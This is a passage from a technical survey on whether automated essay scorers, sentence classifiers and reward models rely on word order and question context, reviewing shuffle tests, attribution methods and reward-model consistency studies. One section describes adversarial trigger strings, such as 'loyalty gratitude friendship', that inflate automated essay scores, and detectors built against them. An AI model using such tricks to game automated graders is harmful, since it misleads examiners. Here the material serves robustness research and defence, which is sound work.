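Singla and colleagues took 100 essays per question and shuffled first the sentences, then the words. They report similar results for words but give no separate figures. Where a score changed, it rose about as often as it fell.

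The shuffled essays should have scored lower. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) explains that shuffling the sentences disconnects the ideas and substantially changes the meaning. Singla and colleagues also showed a sample of altered essays to two experienced raters, who agreed that the shuffled ones deserved lower scores. In most of their comments, the raters said they couldn't understand the text.

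A pure bag-of-words scorer would have given the shuffled essays the same scores as the originals. SkipFlow's 10% may have arisen because it used only the start of each essay. In an example that Singla and colleagues analyzed, nothing after the first 30% of the text contributed to SkipFlow's score. Shuffling the sentences changes which ones come first, which could raise or lower the score even if SkipFlow ignored order within the part it used.

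### Ranking words by influence

To find out which words a score depended on, Singla and colleagues used a method called *integrated gradients*. It starts from a blank input and turns it into the essay in small steps. At each step it measures how strongly the score responds to each part of the input. If F is the scorer, x the essay in numerical form and b the blank input, the attribution of part i is

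$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the essay's score and the blank's score. In the first section's model, which gives each word one weight, a word's attribution is that weight, wherever the word appears in the sentence.

In MANN, a neural scorer, the same word could raise the score of one essay and lower that of another, though its effect kept the same direction within a single essay. A scorer that ignores word order could also behave this way, because a word's effect can depend on which other words are present without depending on where they are. In the BERT-based scorer, much of the attribution went to common words and to the markers that BERT adds at the beginning and end of a text.

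Singla and colleagues also report that shuffling sentences changed the attributions by less than 0.002%. This is hard to reconcile with SkipFlow's 10% change in score, since the attributions have to add up to the score.

They then deleted the words with the lowest attributions. The BERT-based scorer kept 95% of its agreement with the graders after one word in four was deleted, and the other two withstood larger deletions. In another test, they kept only the 40% of an essay's words with the highest attributions, shuffled them and scored the result. Each scorer's mark changed by one point out of 30, as the table shows.

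That is a single essay, and the BERT-based scorer had originally given it 4 out of 30, so the score could not fall much. The selection also favors a high score because it discards the words that lowered it.

Averages for the 30-point question are more mixed. With the top 40% of the words, SkipFlow's score fell for 44% of essays and rose for 36%, by 3% to 4% of the range in each direction. MANN's score fell for 88% of essays, by an average of 5.8% of the range, or nearly two points. The BERT-based scorer's score fell for almost all essays, but the size of the drop is unclear. The printed value is 0.23, supposedly a percentage of the range, but on the same scale an empty essay loses only 0.52. If these values are fractions, the BERT-based scorer's score fell by 23% of the range, about seven points, and the single example is misleading.

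Singla and colleagues concluded that the scorers had become bag-of-words models. This claim is about how the scorers behave, since all three networks could have used word order. Other researchers had shown that BERT's internal states contain a good deal of grammatical information, but a scorer built on BERT may not use it. The evidence for the conclusion is fairly strong for MANN, but for the BERT-based scorer it rests mostly on the shuffling result, without separate figures for words.

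### Overstability and oversensitivity

A scorer is *overstable* if its score stays the same when an essay's meaning changes, and *oversensitive* if its score changes when the meaning hardly does. Shuffling tests for overstability, as does inserting a falsehood. When Singla and colleagues put "the world is flat" at the start of an essay, the three scores went from 24, 18 and 21 out of 30 to 25, 18 and 22.

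To test for oversensitivity, the researchers searched for short strings of words that would change the score of almost any essay. The search began with "the" repeated several times and replaced each word with whichever one moved the scores furthest in the desired direction. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's score for every essay on one question, by an average of half the score range. Across the five questions with reported results, the best three-word strings raised SkipFlow's score for between 43% and 100% of essays, depending on the question.

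A scorer that relies on individual words will tend to have both faults, even though they sound like opposites. Reordering the words does not lower the score, while adding a word with a large weight raises it considerably. Some of the most effective words were rare in the training essays and occurred mostly with one grade. For example, "homesickness" was associated with the top grade on one of the reading questions.

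### Detecting the altered essays

Singla and colleagues left the scorers as they were and proposed two detectors to flag suspicious essays for a human grader.

The first method looks for inserted trigger words. Their attributions were on average three times as large as those of words in a normal essay. A small network given only the attributions detected essays with triggers 94.3% of the time on average, in a test set where half the essays contained triggers. For one of the narrative questions, its accuracy was 99%, compared with 60% for a baseline that used BERT's representation of the text.

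The second detector uses GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how unpredictable the text is. On three questions, it correctly classified 98% to 100% of shuffled essays and at least 99% of normal ones. It caught only 80% to 83% of essays that had some words replaced with similar ones.

In a small pilot at a language-testing company, 3 experts and 20 test-takers tried to fool the deployed scorer. The detectors had an F1 score of 0.89 against most of the tricks, including nonsense and repetition, but 0.48 against bad grammar and partial copying of the question. Many honest candidates also write ungrammatically or repeat part of the question.

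A detector like this protects the exam but doesn't make the scorer any better at reading. Role-swapped text would probably get past the second detector, because GPT-2 should not assign "the placebo outperformed the drug" a much lower probability than the true sentence.

### Did the human grades depend on order?

The scorers were trained on human grades, so training would teach them to use order only if order helped predict those grades. Every training essay was in the order its author had chosen. The scorers never saw the same words with two different grades, which is the one case where a scorer that ignores order is certain to get a grade wrong.

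Graders presumably give lower marks to badly organized essays, but a scorer may be able to predict those marks without following the argument, because students who organize badly may also write less and use a narrower vocabulary. Mayfield and Black (2020), in *Should You Fine-Tune BERT for Automated Essay Scoring?*, found that fine-tuned BERT did about as well as classical models, a family that includes linear models on bag-of-words features. This suggests that there was little to gain from a network that could use order fully, though the classical models are not a clean word-only baseline, since some of their features may carry a little information about order.

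Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2018) ran a more direct test in *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*. They trained an earlier neural scorer, which processes the words in sequence and then averages the results, on the ASAP essays. Its agreement with the graders was 0.739. They then made ten copies of each high-scoring essay with the sentences shuffled. The scorer ranked the original above its copy only 43% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Evidently, the scorer could agree well with human graders without being sensitive to sentence order.

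Farag and colleagues also showed that a network can learn this order if its training data require it. A separate model that they trained to tell ordered from shuffled passages ranked the original first 94.6% of the time. When they trained it jointly with the essay scorer, the combined system got 77% of the pairs right, and its agreement with the graders barely fell, to 0.724. But when they instead gave the shuffled essays a target grade of zero, agreement on ordinary essays fell to 0.449.

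Topic seems much easier to learn than order. *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019) describes a system with one component for relevance to the question and another for coherence. The relevance component needed 3 passes through its training data and the coherence component needed 120, partly because an essay can be shuffled in many ways. Adding these components raised agreement from between 0.12 and 0.18 to 0.65 on data that included shuffled essays and 0.88 on data that included off-topic ones.

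So the 2021 result may be due as much to the data as to the networks. We can't tell from the ASAP grades whether the graders paid little attention to order or paid attention to something that usually comes with good vocabulary. The two raters' reaction to the shuffled essays favors the second explanation, at least when the order is completely scrambled.

### Essays by language learners

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, dispute the bag-of-words conclusion. They fine-tuned BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on essays by learners of English, and also asked general-purpose language models to grade the essays without any examples. In one test they swapped 30% of the words in half the sentences. In another they left the sentences intact and shuffled them across the whole essay. These are the average changes for essays from TOEFL, an English exam, on a scale of 1 to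 5:

| Scorer | Agreement with graders (QWK) | Words swapped | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.736 | −1.26 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | 0.739 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| DeBERTa | 0.741 | −1.24 | −0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.408 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.380 | −0.80 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.390 | −0.41 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.297 | −0.17 | −0.23 |

BERT's scores fell by almost a third of the range when about 15% of the words were out of place, so it clearly wasn't acting as a bag-of-words model on these essays. Changing the order of the sentences, however, barely affected its scores.

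The way the essays were graded may explain the difference from the 2021 results. Language exams mark grammar, and learners sometimes put words in the wrong order, so a scorer could learn from TOEFL grades to use word order within a sentence without understanding what the sentence means. Misspelling words in half the sentences also lowered BERT's scores by 0.92 points, so both drops could be penalties for bad English. Wang and colleagues did not test role-swapped sentences, which would distinguish such penalties from sensitivity to meaning.

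The scorers that agreed best with the graders were also the least sensitive to sentence order, so choosing a scorer by agreement alone would have meant choosing one whose scores hardly changed when an essay's sentences were shuffled. Fine-tuning can reduce this trade-off. Training GPT-3.5 on a few hundred graded essays brought its agreement with the graders close to BERT's, and most of the fine-tuned versions still gave lower scores to essays with shuffled sentences.

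### Recent tests with repeated, generic and off-topic text

Fine-tuned BERT-type scorers still have crude weaknesses. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) found that a DeBERTa-based scorer gave an essay a higher score when a second copy was pasted after the first. Walsh and Ivan (2026) report in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* that the average gain was 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6. They tried the same trick on a newer system and got the opposite result.

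Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs a test that describes a difficult situation and asks students what they would do. Their system uses GPT-5-series models to identify features of a short written response, such as signs of collaboration, and a regression to turn those features into a score from 1 to 5. On 545 responses with an average score of 3.11, duplicating the text lowered the average to 2.82. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised it slightly, to 3.28. Walsh and Ivan did not test the system on a response made up entirely of generic text.

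They also paired each response with exactly one wrong question, so that differences in general quality cancel out. The average score fell to 1.69 when the question was about a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it was about the same skill. Since the lowest possible score is 1, responses kept about 33% of their points above the minimum when the skill was different and about 65% when it was the same.

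Walsh and Ivan regard these penalties as appropriate. The 65% could also mean that much of the score comes from talking about collaboration in general, whatever the situation. But a student who describes good teamwork in the wrong scenario has still shown some understanding of teamwork, and a human rater might give partial credit too. Walsh and Ivan had no human ratings of the re-paired responses for comparison.

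Walsh and Ivan corrupted letters at random rather than shuffling words. With 30% of the characters altered, the average score was still 2.98, and it fell steeply only beyond 35%. A model that can recover the sense of such damaged text might also unscramble a short response, so a small drop in score after shuffling would be hard to interpret. Swapping the roles of the people in a response would be more informative. In one of the test's scenarios, Kendra pushes a strict schedule for a group project, while her co-leader Alex wants more input from the group. "Kendra should ask the group before setting deadlines" is sensible advice, but "The group should ask Kendra before setting deadlines" uses the same words to recommend nearly the reverse.

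## Sentence classifiers tested with scrambled sentences

Singla and colleagues concluded that their essay scorers ignored word order, mainly because shuffling barely changed the scores. That inference can be wrong for several reasons, and the evidence for this is clearest in classifiers, simpler scorers that assign a sentence or a pair of sentences to one of a few categories. Each test item is short and has one correct label, so it is easier to work out how well the label can be predicted from the words alone.

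Most of this research dates from 2020 to 2022 and used BERT, RoBERTa and similar models, which are far smaller than today's. Their accuracies are outdated, but the problems of interpretation apply to any scorer. There are also some newer results on current language models.

### Natural language inference and HANS

The MNLI and SNLI datasets test *natural language inference*. The model is given a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, and neutral otherwise. If the premise is "Every patient on the drug recovered", then "Some patients recovered" is an entailment, "One patient on the drug stayed ill" is a contradiction, and "The drug is expensive" is neutral. The task resembles scoring an answer against a prompt, because both depend on how two texts relate.

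Models trained on MNLI tend to predict entailment when the words of the two sentences overlap, as RoBERTa did with the earlier pair about the doctor and the president. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the HANS dataset in 2019 to expose this tendency, so the hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of its sentence pairs.

HANS has three kinds of overlap. In *lexical overlap* pairs, as in the doctor and president pair, the hypothesis can take its words from anywhere in the premise. In *subsequence* pairs, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words, as in "The nurse near the patient slept" and "The patient slept". In *constituent* pairs, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, as in "If the nurse slept, the patient called" and "The nurse slept".

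### How many predictions survive shuffling

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on seven tasks from the GLUE benchmark collection. For the six tasks with two possible labels, they kept only items that a classifier had labeled correctly, balanced the two labels, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each item. Accuracy was therefore 100% before shuffling, and guessing would give 50%. They also tried shuffling runs of three words and swapping two random nouns.

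| Task | What the classifier decides | Still correct, words shuffled | Three-word runs shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| RTE | Does the hypothesis follow from the passage? | 75.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 89.4% | 96.5% |
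| SST-2 | Is the film review positive or negative? | 84.0% | 90.6% | 97.8% |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% |

The seventh task, rating how similar two sentences are, hardly suffered either. The classifiers' rank correlation with human ratings went from 0.897 to 0.878.

These percentages slightly overstate the problem. Half the QQP items are pairs of different questions, and scrambling one question doesn't make it a duplicate of the other, so keeping the "not duplicate" label is reasonable. But even if the classifiers kept all of those predictions, they must also have kept at least 66% of their "duplicate" predictions for the total to reach 83.2%. The same calculation gives at least 79% for QNLI but only 51% for RTE, so the RTE classifiers may have changed nearly half of their entailment predictions.

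The noun swaps are closer to the role-swapped texts described earlier. One swap turned a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions into one about how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions, and RoBERTa was still 99% confident that the passage answered it. Some swaps don't change the correct label. A glowing review stays positive when two nouns are exchanged, so the 97.8% for film reviews is not a fault, but the 96.5% for sentences with the same meaning is more worrying.

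In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both the premise and the hypothesis, in 100 different ways per pair. Their headline result is that RoBERTa labeled at least one shuffle correctly for 98.7% of MNLI pairs. This is weak evidence that it ignores word order, because a model guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. The average share of shuffles labeled correctly is more useful: 71% for pairs that RoBERTa had labeled correctly in their normal order and 38% for pairs it had got wrong. A true bag-of-words model would never change its label, so its figures would be 100% and 0%. RoBERTa therefore tolerated shuffling to some extent, but word order still affected its labels.

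### HANS with the words shuffled

Kavumba and colleagues shuffled the words within both sentences of each HANS pair and tested two versions of RoBERTa, one trained on MNLI and one on SNLI, each with 16 examples per label. Each version filled a blank between the two sentences with "yes", "maybe" or "no". The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

| Training data | Kind of overlap | Entailed, normal order | Entailed, shuffled | Not entailed, normal order | Not entailed, shuffled |
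|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Lexical | 99.0% | 92.3% | 9.3% | 6.8% |
| MNLI | Subsequence | 99.6% | 89.5% | 3.9% | 7.6% |
| MNLI | Constituent | 97.4% | 89.9% | 8.9% | 12.4% |
| SNLI | Lexical | 87.8% | 80.7% | 57.0% | 16.7% |
| SNLI | Subsequence | 90.9% | 85.2% | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| SNLI | Constituent | 95.3% | 75.8% | 17.6% | 25.8% |

Kavumba and colleagues conclude that the models hardly rely on meaning. For the MNLI version, the best evidence for this is still its failure on the misleading pairs in normal word order, where accuracy was too low for shuffling to reduce it much further.

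The SNLI version is an exception. Its accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs fell from 57.0% to 16.7% after shuffling, so it had been using word order to reject many of them. The estimate is rough, with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs. Shuffling only the entailed pairs would have shown a drop of seven points, about the same as for the MNLI version, and a tester might have concluded that both versions ignored word order. A shuffle test can easily miss that a model uses word order if the words alone already suggest the right label.

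### Words alone may settle the task

Shuffling can lower a scorer's accuracy only if the task requires word order, and classifying film reviews mostly doesn't. Pham and colleagues looked at reviews that RoBERTa labeled correctly in all five shuffles and identified the word that most influenced each label. When a standard dictionary listed that word as positive, the review was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the review was negative 94% of the time. A person fluent in English could also classify many of these reviews from a single word such as "thrilling".

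Using words in this way may be reasonable for reviews, but it is a shortcut for questions and answers. Pham and colleagues found 15 attention heads (components that link words to one another) in the RoBERTa classifier for QNLI that matched similar words in the question and the passage, regardless of position. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy on unshuffled items from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the shuffling result because it comes from how the classifier handles normal text.

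Current language models can also do well on scrambled text when it contains the answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three models solve problems and write out their reasoning. They then shuffled all the words of each model's reasoning, gave the shuffled text back to the same model with the question, and made the model answer immediately. The table compares the results with those for intact reasoning and no reasoning.

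| Model | Math, intact | Math, shuffled | Math, none | Code, intact | Code, shuffled | Code, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1, 32B | 78.0% | 77.7% | 0.0% | 55.9% | 0.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | 91.3% | 62.2% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 31.1% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, 671B | 88.7% | 89.7% | 0.0% | 63.5% | 27.2% | 0.0% |

Two of the three models answered competition math problems as well from scrambled reasoning as from intact. But each answer is a whole number that normally appears in the reasoning, often several times. When Chen and colleagues hid the answer in otherwise intact reasoning, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%, and when they hid every digit, it fell to zero.

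Adding a false answer up to three times as often as the true one made no difference to GPT-OSS's accuracy on intact reasoning and little difference on shuffled reasoning, so the models weren't simply picking the most frequent number. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models treat the reasoning as an unordered set of constraints, though they call this speculative. The effect of shuffling depends on the task. In the code tests, where the output has to be in the right order, all three models wrote far fewer correct programs after the shuffle.

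### A model may recover the order

Most short sets of English words have few sensible orders, so a capable model may be able to reconstruct the original order. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, tested this with GPT-2. They gave it 43 tokens of ordinary text followed by seven tokens in unknown order, and had it calculate the probability of each of the 5,040 possible orders. The true order was the most probable 83% of the time. The texts came from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, so the figure may be lower for new text.

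The original word order is harder to recover when the text is longer and there is less context. For Wikipedia sentences without punctuation, the researchers searched for an order to which GPT-2 assigned a high probability. They compared it with the original using BLEU, which measures shared short runs of words and gives identical texts a score of 100. The score was 77 for sentences of five to nine words and 31 for sentences of 40 to 49 words.

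The most likely word order can also change a sentence's meaning. One original sentence said that an essay by Mao furthered a thesis by Marx and Lenin. The reconstruction was fluent, but it credited the essay to Marx and Lenin and the thesis to Mao. Likewise, a model that unscrambles either of the drug sentences from the first section will probably produce the more common claim, that the drug outperformed the placebo, even if the original said the opposite.

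A model may not need the exact word order to understand roughly what a text means. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tests recent language models on scrambled fixed expressions, which normally have only one accepted order. The models often explained an expression correctly but failed to put its words back in order.

### Order may survive the shuffle

A shuffle also leaves some of the original order in place. If a sentence has n different words, a random shuffle keeps any given pair of neighbors together and in order with probability 1/n. There are n − 1 such pairs, so on average about one stays intact, regardless of length. That is about one of the five pairs in a six-word sentence, but only about one of the 99 in a hundred-word answer.

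Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) show in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that such remnants can matter. They studied versions of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained from the start on sentences with shuffled words. After ordinary fine-tuning, these models scored on average only about 3 points below a normal RoBERTa on GLUE, which seemed to imply that word order hardly mattered for learning language.

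Ravishankar and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence, using a model's internal representations of those words. The classifier was right 80% to 82% of the time for the normal RoBERTa, 65% to 72% for the one trained on shuffled words, and 50% to 53%, about the level of guessing, for a model with no information about position.

Part of the explanation is that the shuffling moved whole words. Language models split rarer words into pieces, so "outperformed" might become "out", "perform" and "ed", and those pieces stayed together and in order. A model could learn from them that adjacent positions belong together. Neighboring words that stayed together by chance also helped, especially in short sentences. Sentence length also carried a little information, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

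How much information about word order these models retained is open to dispute. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) examines the same shuffled RoBERTa and reports that its internal states represent every type of grammatical relation considerably less well. The paper describes the model as sensitive only to which words occur together in a sentence. That seems too strong given the 65% to 72%, but both results fit a model that retained weak and mostly local information about word order.

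These models also did worse on tasks that depend on word order. On WinoGrande, which asks whom a pronoun refers to, the normal RoBERTa had an accuracy of 62.9% and the shuffled one 55.7%, while guessing gives 50%. As an example of this kind of task, Ravishankar and colleagues give a sentence in which Sid explains his theory to Mark but "he couldn't convince him". Only the word order shows that Sid did the explaining and is therefore "he".

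When a scorer is trained on normal text and tested on shuffled text, the word-order information that survives shuffling is probably mainly in pairs of words that stay next to each other by chance. These pairs don't explain most of the results above. Sinha and colleagues found that models such as RoBERTa still gave the correct label to 66% of the shuffles that preserved the fewest neighboring pairs.

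### People also understand scrambled sentences

People use word order but tolerate scrambling to some extent, so a classifier that tolerates scrambling may not be blind to order. Ravishankar and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study by Mollica and colleagues (2020), in which the brain's language areas responded about as strongly to scrambled sentences as to normal ones, provided words that belong together stayed close. When scrambling moved those words far apart, the response fell to the level for lists of unconnected words. The similar response doesn't show that people understood the scrambled sentences, though. Pham and colleagues cite Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), who found that people can disregard word order when one interpretation is much more plausible than the other.

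Sinha and colleagues asked two experts to label 200 scrambled MNLI pairs. One was right 58% of the time and the other 38%, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers had chosen only shuffles that RoBERTa labeled correctly, so its score was 100% by design, which weakens their conclusion that people are much worse at this than RoBERTa. A fairer comparison uses the pairs that RoBERTa had also labeled correctly in normal order. The better expert scored 65% on these, not far below RoBERTa's average of 71% over all shuffles of such pairs. The other expert scored 41%. With only two people, and shuffles chosen because RoBERTa got them right, the study can't settle how people and models compare, but it doesn't show that people are unable to match RoBERTa's tolerance for scrambling.

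### A falling score may only reflect unfamiliar text

Shuffling a sentence can lower a classifier's score because the classifier handles disordered text poorly, even when the meaning can still be recovered from the words. Whitammer and colleagues tested this on BERT, which labeled 83.7% of MNLI sentence pairs correctly in normal order and 65.5% after shuffling. They then used GPT-2 to rearrange the shuffled words into a likely order, and BERT's accuracy rose to 79.4%. GPT-2 had no access to the original sentences, so its rearrangements contained no more information about them than the shuffled versions did. About three quarters of the drop therefore came from BERT's difficulty with disordered text. The highest accuracy possible on these pairs from the words alone, without their original order, is at least 79.4%.

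Chen and colleagues' code results include an even clearer case. OLMo solved 7.6% of the programming problems with no reasoning but only 0.3% with shuffled reasoning. Losing the information in the reasoning could at worst have reduced its accuracy to 7.6%, so the shuffled text itself must have reduced it further.

The same ambiguity affects measurements inside current models. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how different language models represent the same sentences. On a standard measure of similarity, two models scored 0.47 when both received the intact sentence, 0.44 when one received a paraphrase and 0.22 when one received scrambled words. These models evidently represent more than which words a sentence contains. But the score for scrambled words could be lower because scrambling removed the sentence's meaning, or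 because the models respond differently from each other to strange input.

Developers can also train a classifier to do worse on scrambled sentences. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs. The share of MNLI pairs with at least one correctly labeled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal pairs went from 90.5% to 90.8%. Pham and colleagues got a milder version of this effect by first training RoBERTa to detect sentences with two words swapped. A reward model trained this way could have a large order gap only because it recognizes scrambled text.

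### Which control settles which doubt

To find out whether a task can be solved from the words alone, a tester needs items with nearly the same words but different labels, such as role-swapped pairs or the misleading half of HANS. A scorer that does well on these uses word order, even if shuffling barely affects its results on other items.

A scorer may be able to recover the original order from shuffled words, so the test needs sentences whose words fit two equally plausible orders. For example, nobody can tell from a shuffled version whether the nurse thanked the patient or the patient thanked the nurse. If a scorer prefers the correct sentence but no longer does when both versions are shuffled, it was using the order. If it does well on shuffled text in general but not on sentences like these, it was probably guessing the usual order or relying on what is plausible.

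A shuffle can leave some of the original word order intact. To check whether this affects the scores, the tester can count the pairs of neighboring words that each shuffle preserves, then compare scores for shuffles that preserve none and shuffles that preserve several. Shuffling pieces of words instead of whole words doesn't isolate the effect of word order, because it also destroys the words. In Chen and colleagues' math test, it reduced accuracy to between 1% and 16%.

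Whitammer and colleagues estimate how much of a drop is caused by unfamiliar text by having a second model put the shuffled words into a fluent order without seeing the original. Any points regained this way did not depend on the original order. For BERT on MNLI, 4.3 of the 18.2 points lost to shuffling were not regained, and some of those may be due to clumsy reconstructions.

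## Reward models shown the wrong question, a generic question or no question

Changing the prompt instead of scrambling the answer keeps the answer fluent and changes only its relation to the question, so a lower score can't be a penalty for bad grammar. "The drug outperformed the placebo" should score high when the report in the prompt supports it, and lower when the report finds the opposite or the prompt asks for a pancake recipe. A reward model could represent the sentence's meaning perfectly and still give it the same score in all three cases.

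Four studies have used versions of this test, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Reward models could barely identify which of two questions an answer belonged to in the earliest study, from 2024, but nearly always could in the latest, from 2026.

### Two similar questions with different answers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a test called Contrast Instructions from pairs of similar questions. In one pair, the first question is what RAM stands for in computing ("Random access memory") and the second is what ROM stands for ("Read-only memory"). The researchers drew the pairs from four public datasets, keeping those with a sentence-embedding similarity between 0.75 and 0.9 so that the two questions looked alike but differed in meaning.

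The first measure, *response consistency*, is how often the answer that belongs to a question outscores the other answer when both are paired with that question. The second, *instruction consistency*, is how often an answer scores higher with its own question than with the other one. Guessing gives 50% on both. The reward models were versions of LLaMA-7B trained on human preferences with the usual ranking loss. For comparison, three of the researchers judged a sample of 100 items by majority vote.

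| Dataset | Response consistency, model | Response consistency, people | Instruction consistency, model | Instruction consistency, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange answers | 50.1% | 81.0% | 48.2% | 82.1% |
| Translations | 56.4% | 89.0% | 48.4% | 84.3% |
| Paraphrased tweets | 60.1% | 83.0% | 48.5% | 81.2% |
| Summaries | 47.7% | 78.0% | 52.6% | 79.2% |
| Average | 53.6% | 82.8% | 49.4% | 81.7% |

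The result for summaries is the most surprising. In the example Shen and colleagues give, one article is about Mary Ann Diano, who lost her home in a storm, and the other is about Denise and Glen Higgs, a couple hoping for a child. Each summary names the people in its own article, so a scorer that only counted shared words would match them correctly. If many of the pairs are like this one, the reward model wasn't even using keywords to connect the summary with the article.

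Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to the standard way of training reward models. That can't be the whole explanation, because Stiennon and colleagues used the same kind of loss in 2020, and their larger reward model nearly always preferred a post's own title to another title from the same forum. Shen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, a method known as LoRA, which may have limited what their models learned.

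Their two measures can also miss a real effect, because the prompts' arbitrary constants affect instruction consistency and the answers' general merits affect response consistency. The following scores are invented:

| | "Random access memory" | "Read-only memory" |
|---|---|---|
| What does RAM stand for? | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| What does ROM stand for? | 2.5 | 4.4 |

"Read-only memory" wins under both questions, so response consistency is 50%. Both answers score higher under the ROM question, so instruction consistency is also 50%. Yet the lead of "Read-only memory" grows from 1.0 under the RAM question to 1.9 under the ROM question, as it should. With A and B for the questions and a and b for their answers, the quantity

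$$D = r(A,a) + r(B,b) - r(A,b) - r(B,a)$$

is 0.9 here. It is the two-prompt case of the permutation described earlier, so the prompts' constants and the answers' general merits cancel. The share of pairs in which D is positive would be a fairer measure of whether a reward model connects answers with questions. Shen and colleagues' results show that any such connection was too weak to decide which answer won, but not that there was none.

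They tried two remedies. One replaces words in the training answers with synonyms, and the other averages an answer's score with the scores of similar training examples. Together, the remedies raised response consistency to 57.3% and instruction consistency to 54.1%, still far below the human figures. They also fine-tuned a reward model on pairs in the test's format, and report that a chatbot trained against it gave more useful answers.

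### Mathematics solutions without their questions

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models that estimate the probability that a worked solution is correct. Two were different sizes of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, and two were based on Llama 3.1. Three of the four are *process reward models*, which give a score after each step, and the researchers used the score after the last step. The fourth is an *outcome reward model*, which scores only the whole solution. The problems came from five datasets, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad questions (OlympiadBench).

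The researchers removed the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. They also replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. In another test, which they call "question shuffling", they re-paired the solutions, swapping whole questions between them without changing the word order within each question. All the questions were mathematical, so even the wrong ones were on the same broad subject.

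The researchers measured how far each score moved, up or down, using 32 solutions per question. Removing the question generally changed the scores least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Between these, altering the numbers had more effect than exchanging questions, particularly on GSM8K. The ranking of the solutions was also most stable when the question was missing, and became more stable as the number of solutions rose from 4 to 32.

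They then used the reward models for best-of-n selection. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four datasets. Two of the paper's averages don't match its results for the individual datasets, so the averages here are recalculated from those results.

| Reward model | n | No selection | Own question | No question | Another question | First half of solution removed | Second half removed |
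|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Skywork, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama, outcome | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama, process | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 29.7 |

The Skywork rows provide little evidence because a strong model wrote the solutions and selection added at most three points even with the question present. The Llama rows are more informative. There, the outcome model raised accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and by 7.4 points, or about 70% as much, without it, but did not raise accuracy when shown a different question.

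Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is internally consistent and don't really understand the problem. The results without a question fit the claim about consistency. But when there is a question, the score evidently depends on it, because the models chose much worse solutions when the question was wrong. A scorer that looked only at the solutions would have chosen the same ones whichever question came with them.

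Even a perfect reader might produce the pattern in the Llama rows. All the candidate solutions are wrong for the exchanged question, so the reader would have no reason to prefer any of them and selection would gain nothing. With no question, it could still find arithmetic errors and missing steps. It could also reconstruct much of the question from some solutions. Suppose Ann has 12 apples and buys 3 bags of 6, and the solution is "3 × 6 = 18, and 12 + 18 = 30". These two calculations contain most of the problem. If many solutions restate the question in this way, removing it takes away little information, while exchanging it introduces a contradiction. This explanation is plausible but untested, since Xu and colleagues did not separate solutions that restate the question from those that don't.

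The large effect of altered numbers isn't a fault either. If Ann starts with 20 apples, the solution above is wrong and its score should fall. But a reward model could also lower the score just because a number in the solution no longer appears in the question, without following the problem. A tester could check for this by swapping numbers within the question. If Ann has 3 apples and buys 12 bags of 6, the question contains the same words and numbers as before, but the right answer is 75.

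The study lacks solutions with flawless reasoning that answer a slightly different question. The three points that the Llama outcome model lost without the question may come from such solutions, where the solver misread the problem but calculated correctly.

### Attention to the context

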